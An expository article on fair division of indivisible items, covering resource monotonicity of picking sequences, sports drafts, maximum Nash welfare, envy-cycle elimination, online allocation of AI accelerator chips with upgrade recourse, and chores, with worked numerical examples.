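In a picking sequence, agents take turns in a fixed order, and whoever has the turn takes the item they like best among those left. Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2021), in *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division*, prove that picking sequences are resource monotonic for goods, provided that a new good only adds a turn at the end of the order. Huang and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*, use the same idea to update a division when a good arrives:

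1. The owner of the first turn compares the new good with the one they took at that turn, keeps the better one and passes on the other.
2. The owner of each later turn does the same with the good passed on to them.
3. The owner of the added turn takes whatever is left.

Suppose Alice and Bob pick alternately, starting with Alice, and a painting turns up after they have divided three goods.

| | piano | rug | clock | painting (new) |
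|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Bob | 4 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

| Turn | Had before | Is offered | Has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Alice | piano | painting | painting |
| 2, Bob | rug | piano | rug |
| 3, Alice | clock | piano | piano |
| 4, Bob | – | clock | clock |

Alice's utility rises from 8 to 14 and Bob's from 7 to 8. Nobody can lose, because people swap only for something they like better.

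They would get the same result by putting everything back and picking again. At each turn, the available goods would be the same as at that turn the first time, plus the one on offer, so the owner's favourite must be either their old choice or the good on offer.

The argument fails if a new good changes the earlier turns. Suppose the order is Alice, Bob when there are two goods but Bob, Alice, Alice when there are three. If both value the goods at 10, 1 and 1, the third good reduces Alice's utility from 10 to 2. The argument also requires additive utilities, because swapping each item for one that is better on its own could still break up a pair, such as two candlesticks, that is worth more together.

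Picking in the same order in every round, known as round-robin, also satisfies EF1. Alice never envies Bob, because she picks before him in each round. Bob likes each of his picks at least as much as the one Alice makes in the next round, so he wouldn't envy her if her first pick were removed.

Agents with unequal claims can take unequal numbers of turns. Chakraborty and colleagues consider parties that divide ministries in proportion to their votes, as parties in Northern Ireland and Denmark have done with picking sequences. One method gives each turn to the party with the fewest turns so far relative to its votes. If party A has 5 million votes, party B has 3 million, and ties go to A, the order is A, B, A, B, A, A, B, A. The largest-remainder method, which causes the Alabama paradox, doesn't produce a picking sequence, because a party can lose a seat when the total number of seats grows.

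Professional sports leagues use round-robin to assign new players, usually letting the weakest team pick first. Coreno and Balbuzanov (2022) prove in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules* that such drafts are the only rules that satisfy EF1, assign every player, are resource monotonic and respect a priority order. Respecting a priority order means that each team prefers its own players to those of any team below it in the order. A team prefers one set of players to another if it can pair them off so that the first set has the better player in every pair.

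A rule that lets the weakest team take all its favourite players at once violates EF1. Coreno and Balbuzanov point out that in 2003 such a rule could have given the Cleveland Cavaliers several of the basketball stars LeBron James, Dwyane Wade and Chris Bosh. Reversing the picking order in every second round is resource monotonic but respects no priority. If two teams rank four players alike, one gets the best and the worst and the other gets the middle two, so neither team has both the better first pick and the better second pick.

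Drafts have two weaknesses. A team can sometimes gain by passing over its favourite player if it knows that nobody else will take that player soon. They can also be wasteful, because they use only rankings and ignore how much more someone likes one item than another. Chakraborty and colleagues give this example:

| | item 1 | item 2 | item 3 | item 4 | item 5 | item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
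| agent 1 | 100 | 99 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| agent 2 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 |

Round-robin gives agent 1 items 1, 3 and 5, so agent 1's utility is 104 and agent 2's is 291. Both would be better off if agent 1 had the first two items and agent 2 the other four, with utilities of 199 and 386. No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee both EF1 and efficiency. In 2021, Chakraborty and colleagues knew of no rule of any kind that was EF1, efficient and resource monotonic for goods.

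### Efficient rules that fail

When goods are divisible, the competitive rule maximises the product of the agents' utilities and is resource monotonic. Maximising the product still gives an efficient, EF1 division when goods are indivisible, but Chakraborty and colleagues show that this rule is no longer resource monotonic.

| | item 1 | item 2 | item 3 | item 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
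| agent 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the first three items, the highest product of utilities is 5 × 2 = 10, with agent 1 getting items 1 and 3 and agent 2 getting item 2. When item 4 arrives, the highest product is 4 × 4 = 16, with agent 1 getting items 3 and 4 and agent 2 getting items 1 and 2. If agent 1 kept items 1 and 3 and agent 2 added item 4 to item 2, the product would be 5 × 3 = 15. Agent 1's utility therefore falls from 5 to 4.

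The next table shows what would happen if the items were divisible.

| Utilities of agents 1 and 2 | three items | four items |
|---|---|---|
| Whole items | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Divisible items | 4, 2.67 | 5, 3.33 |

In the divisible case, the agents share item 1. When item 4 arrives, agent 1's share of item 1 shrinks from two thirds to one third, so agent 1 loses 1 unit of utility but gains 2 from the new item. If items cannot be split, agent 1 can only keep item 1 or give it up and lose 3 units. The proof for divisible goods relied on utilities changing gradually as the amount to be divided grows, but utilities change in jumps when items are indivisible.

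Envy-cycle elimination, another well-known method, hands out goods one at a time, each to someone whom nobody envies. If there is no such person, some of the agents form a ring in which each prefers the next one's share, and each takes the share it prefers. The result is always EF1. Chakraborty and colleagues study a version that always chooses the good and the eligible agent with the largest gain in utility. In their example, agent 2 at first envies agent 1, so agent 1 has to wait and agent 3 gets a good worth 4. If a good is added, agent 1 gets it and agent 2 gets the good that had caused its envy. Agent 1 then no longer has to wait and takes the good that agent 3 would have had, which leaves agent 3 with nothing.

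A version of the adjusted winner procedure divides goods that cannot be split between two agents. It lines up the goods, starting with those that agent 1 values most relative to agent 2. Agent 1 takes goods from the front until they are worth at least as much to agent 1 as the remaining goods, not counting the next one in line. Suppose the goods in line are worth 8, 4 and 10 to agent 1, who takes the first two and gets 12. If a new good worth 2 to agent 1 joins at the front, agent 1 stops after taking the goods worth 2 and 8, and gets 10 instead of 12.

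Chakraborty and colleagues note that other versions of envy-cycle elimination and adjusted winner might pass these particular tests. No version of the maximum product rule can pass, because the division with the maximum product in their example is unique both before and after item 4 is added.

### Goods worth 0 or 1

Maximising the product becomes resource monotonic again if each agent either wants a good or doesn't, so that every good is worth 1 or 0 to them. Suksompong and Teh proved this in *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* (2022) for a version of the rule that breaks ties in a fixed way. Ties matter because if Alice and Bob want the same three goods, one of them must get two. If the rule gave two to Alice at first, but gave two to Bob once a good that neither wants was added, Alice would be worse off.

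The proof is easiest to follow when everyone has equal claims. Suppose a good is added and someone ends up worse off. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (Suksompong and Teh, 2023) uses a result that guarantees two chains of swaps between someone who lost, Alice, and someone who gained, Bob. In the old division, one chain could have moved one unit of utility from Alice to Bob without affecting anyone else. In the new division, the other could move one unit from Bob back to Alice.

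Moving a unit from one person to another raises the product whenever the first has at least two more than the second. Both divisions maximise the product, so Alice had at most one more unit than Bob in the old division, and Bob has at most one more than Alice in the new one. Since she lost at least one unit and he gained at least one, they must have swapped amounts, for example from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3. The fixed tie-breaking rule excludes this, because it would mean breaking a tie in different ways.

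The 2023 paper extends the result to cases where some goods make others redundant. For example, a student may want several courses but no more than one on Monday mornings. Each additional good must still add either 0 or 1 to a person's utility, and never more to a bundle than to a smaller bundle within it. The result also holds when people have unequal claims, and for other rules that maximise a sum of concave functions of the utilities.

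Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, ask whether any other rule could do as well. In their example with eight goods, agent 1 wants the first four and agent 2 wants the last six. Maximising the product gives each agent four goods. Giving agent 1 only the first two and agent 2 the other six is also efficient and envy-free. Ruling out this second allocation requires conditions that compare different problems.

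Brandl and colleagues prove that with two agents, a rule must maximise the product if it meets these six conditions:

- The rule satisfies EF1.
- It is resource monotonic.
- Nobody can gain by lying about which goods they want.
- Relabelling the goods doesn't change anyone's utility.
- Each good that the rule hands out goes to someone who wants it.
- The rule hands out every good that somebody wants and no others.

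Resource monotonicity also requires the rule to break ties consistently. If two goods-sharing problems each have the same odd number of wanted goods and either agent could get the extra one, the same agent must get it in both. Without resource monotonicity, a rule meeting the other five conditions could favour agent 1 in one problem and agent 2 in the other.

The proof describes each problem by how many goods only agent 1 wants, how many only agent 2 wants and how many both want. With three agents, the same description requires seven numbers, and the argument doesn't readily extend. Brandl and colleagues give another characterisation for any number of agents, but it doesn't use resource monotonicity.

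### Goods that arrive over time

Huang and Teh study goods that arrive one by one, with nothing known about what will come next. Their motivating case is several teams that share a growing pool of AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. If the first assignment of each chip is final, no method can guarantee every team any positive fraction of its maximin share. Reassigning chips can help, but a team that loses capacity may be unable to finish a planned experiment. Huang and Teh therefore allow only reassignments that leave every team at least as well off, in one of two senses:

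- With item-level upgrades, a team keeps each chip or gets a different one in its place that it values at least as much.
- With bundle-level upgrades, only the total value of a team's chips must not fall.

Exchanging two chips worth 3 each for one worth 7 is a bundle-level upgrade but not an item-level one. The bundle-level condition is resource monotonicity applied to the goods in the order they arrive. It is less demanding than resource monotonicity for a rule, because the division may depend on that order.

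Picking sequences allow only item-level upgrades, and with two teams they can guarantee each team two thirds of its maximin share. Team 1 takes the first of every three turns and team 2 takes the other two. Team 1 values each of its picks at least as much as either of the next two, so it gets at least a third of the total value. Its maximin share is at most half the total, so a third is at least two thirds of that share. Before team 2's first turn, team 1 has taken only one chip. However team 2 would divide the chips into two bundles, at least one bundle is still complete, so the remaining chips are worth at least its maximin share. Team 2 takes the first two of every three turns from then on, so it gets at least two thirds of their value.

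No method restricted to item-level upgrades can guarantee more than two thirds of the maximin share. Suppose two teams divide 30 chips worth 1 each, and then a chip worth 30 arrives. Each team's maximin share is 15 before the large chip arrives and 30 afterwards. If each team starts with 15 small chips, the team that gets the large chip can give up only one small chip. The other team then has 16, just over half of its new maximin share. Starting with 10 and 20 is better, because the team with 10 can take the large chip and leave the other with 21. But until then, the team with 10 has only two thirds of its maximin share. As the number of small chips grows, the best guarantee for both stages approaches two thirds.

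For $n$ teams, the limit comes from a similar calculation. To get a fraction $\alpha$ of its maximin share, the team that starts on turn $i$ needs about $\alpha/(n-i+1)$ of the turns from then on. These fractions can't add up to more than one, so

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n\right) \le 1.$$

With three teams this gives 6/11, but because turns come in whole numbers, the best possible guarantee is exactly ½. With many teams, picking sequences get extremely close to the limit, which falls roughly like $1/\ln n$. Knowing the teams' exact values rather than only their rankings doesn't improve the guarantee with up to 33 teams, and improves it very little with more. If the division must also satisfy EF1, the best guarantee drops to $1/n$, because EF1 spreads the early small chips too evenly.

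Bundle-level upgrades do much better. In the example with the large chip, one team can hand over all 15 of its small chips and take the large one, so both teams get their full maximin share.

| Number of teams | Item-level upgrades: best possible | Bundle-level upgrades: achieved | Bundle-level upgrades: upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 10/11 |
| 10 | below 0.342 | 0.53 | 10/11 |
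| very many | close to 0 | just over 1/2 | 10/11 |

The division is also efficient after every arrival when there are two teams, and it satisfies EF1 when there are three or more. This is possible because each update starts from the existing division. Bu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximability Landscape of Welfare Maximization within Fair Allocations* that continuing envy-cycle elimination from an EF1 division never lowers anyone's value. Agent 3 lost everything in the earlier example because the method started from scratch.

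The 10/11 limit applies even if all the teams value the chips alike. Huang and Teh construct a series of goods in which some team must have at least 72 just before the last good arrives. After it arrives, any division that gives everyone more than 10/11 of their maximin share gives that team exactly 66, so it would lose at least 6. If the goods could be divided from scratch, everyone could get their full maximin share, so the limit comes entirely from the condition that nobody may lose. For three teams, the best possible guarantee is between 2/3 and 10/11.

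Forecasts of future chips help only if they are reliable. If the teams expect the large chip and insist on full maximin shares once it comes, one team must end up with only that chip. Under item-level upgrades, a team's number of chips never falls, so this team can hold at most one small chip before then. If the large chip never arrives, the team is left with almost nothing.

### Taking turns with chores

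Picking sequences are not resource-monotonic when the items are chores. Suppose Alice picks first and Bob second, and each takes the chore they mind least. If there is only one chore, with a disutility of 10, Alice has to do it. If someone adds a chore with a disutility of 1, Alice takes that one and leaves the other to Bob. Adding the chore lowers her burden from 10 to 1, and removing it raises her burden back to 10, which resource monotonicity forbids.

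The reason is that when the procedure for inserting a new good is applied to a chore, the owner of each existing turn keeps the lighter of two chores and passes on the heavier, so no existing turn gets worse. The turn added at the end gets the chore that is left. Resource monotonicity requires that nobody be worse off when goods are added, but extra chores should not make anyone better off.

One might add the new turn at the beginning instead. *On picking sequences for chores* (2022) plans its sequences in a similar way, by deciding who gets the worst chore, then the next worst, and so on, and then letting people pick in the reverse order. Its aim is to limit each person's burden relative to their maximin share, but the approach is also resource monotonic if everyone ranks the chores alike. In the example, Alice would still do the heavy chore and Bob would do the new one. If rankings differ,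 it can fail:

| | ironing | dishes (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 5 |
| Bob | 10 | 1 |

Bob does the ironing when it is the only chore. When the dishes are added, Alice gets the new first turn and takes the ironing, so Bob's burden falls from 10 to 1.

There appear to be no published results on resource monotonicity for chores that cannot be split. However, a version of the argument for divisible bads still works. For chores, EF1 means that any envy disappears after removing one chore from the envious person's own share. Suppose two flatmates have four loads of laundry and four meals to cook, with these disutilities:

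| | each load of laundry | each meal |
|---|---|---|
| flatmate 1 | 1 | 4 |
| flatmate 2 | 4 | 1 |

If flatmate 1 does all the laundry and flatmate 2 cooks all the meals, each bears 4. An efficient rule must therefore leave at least one of them with at most 4. If it is flatmate 1, removing the laundry raises their burden to 8, because EF1 then requires each flatmate to cook two meals. If it is flatmate 2, removing the meals has the same effect. So no efficient rule that satisfies EF1 can be resource monotonic for whole chores.

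The conflict arises only when different piles are compared. Mahara (2025) proved in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* that any single pile of chores has a division that is both efficient and EF1, settling a long-open question.
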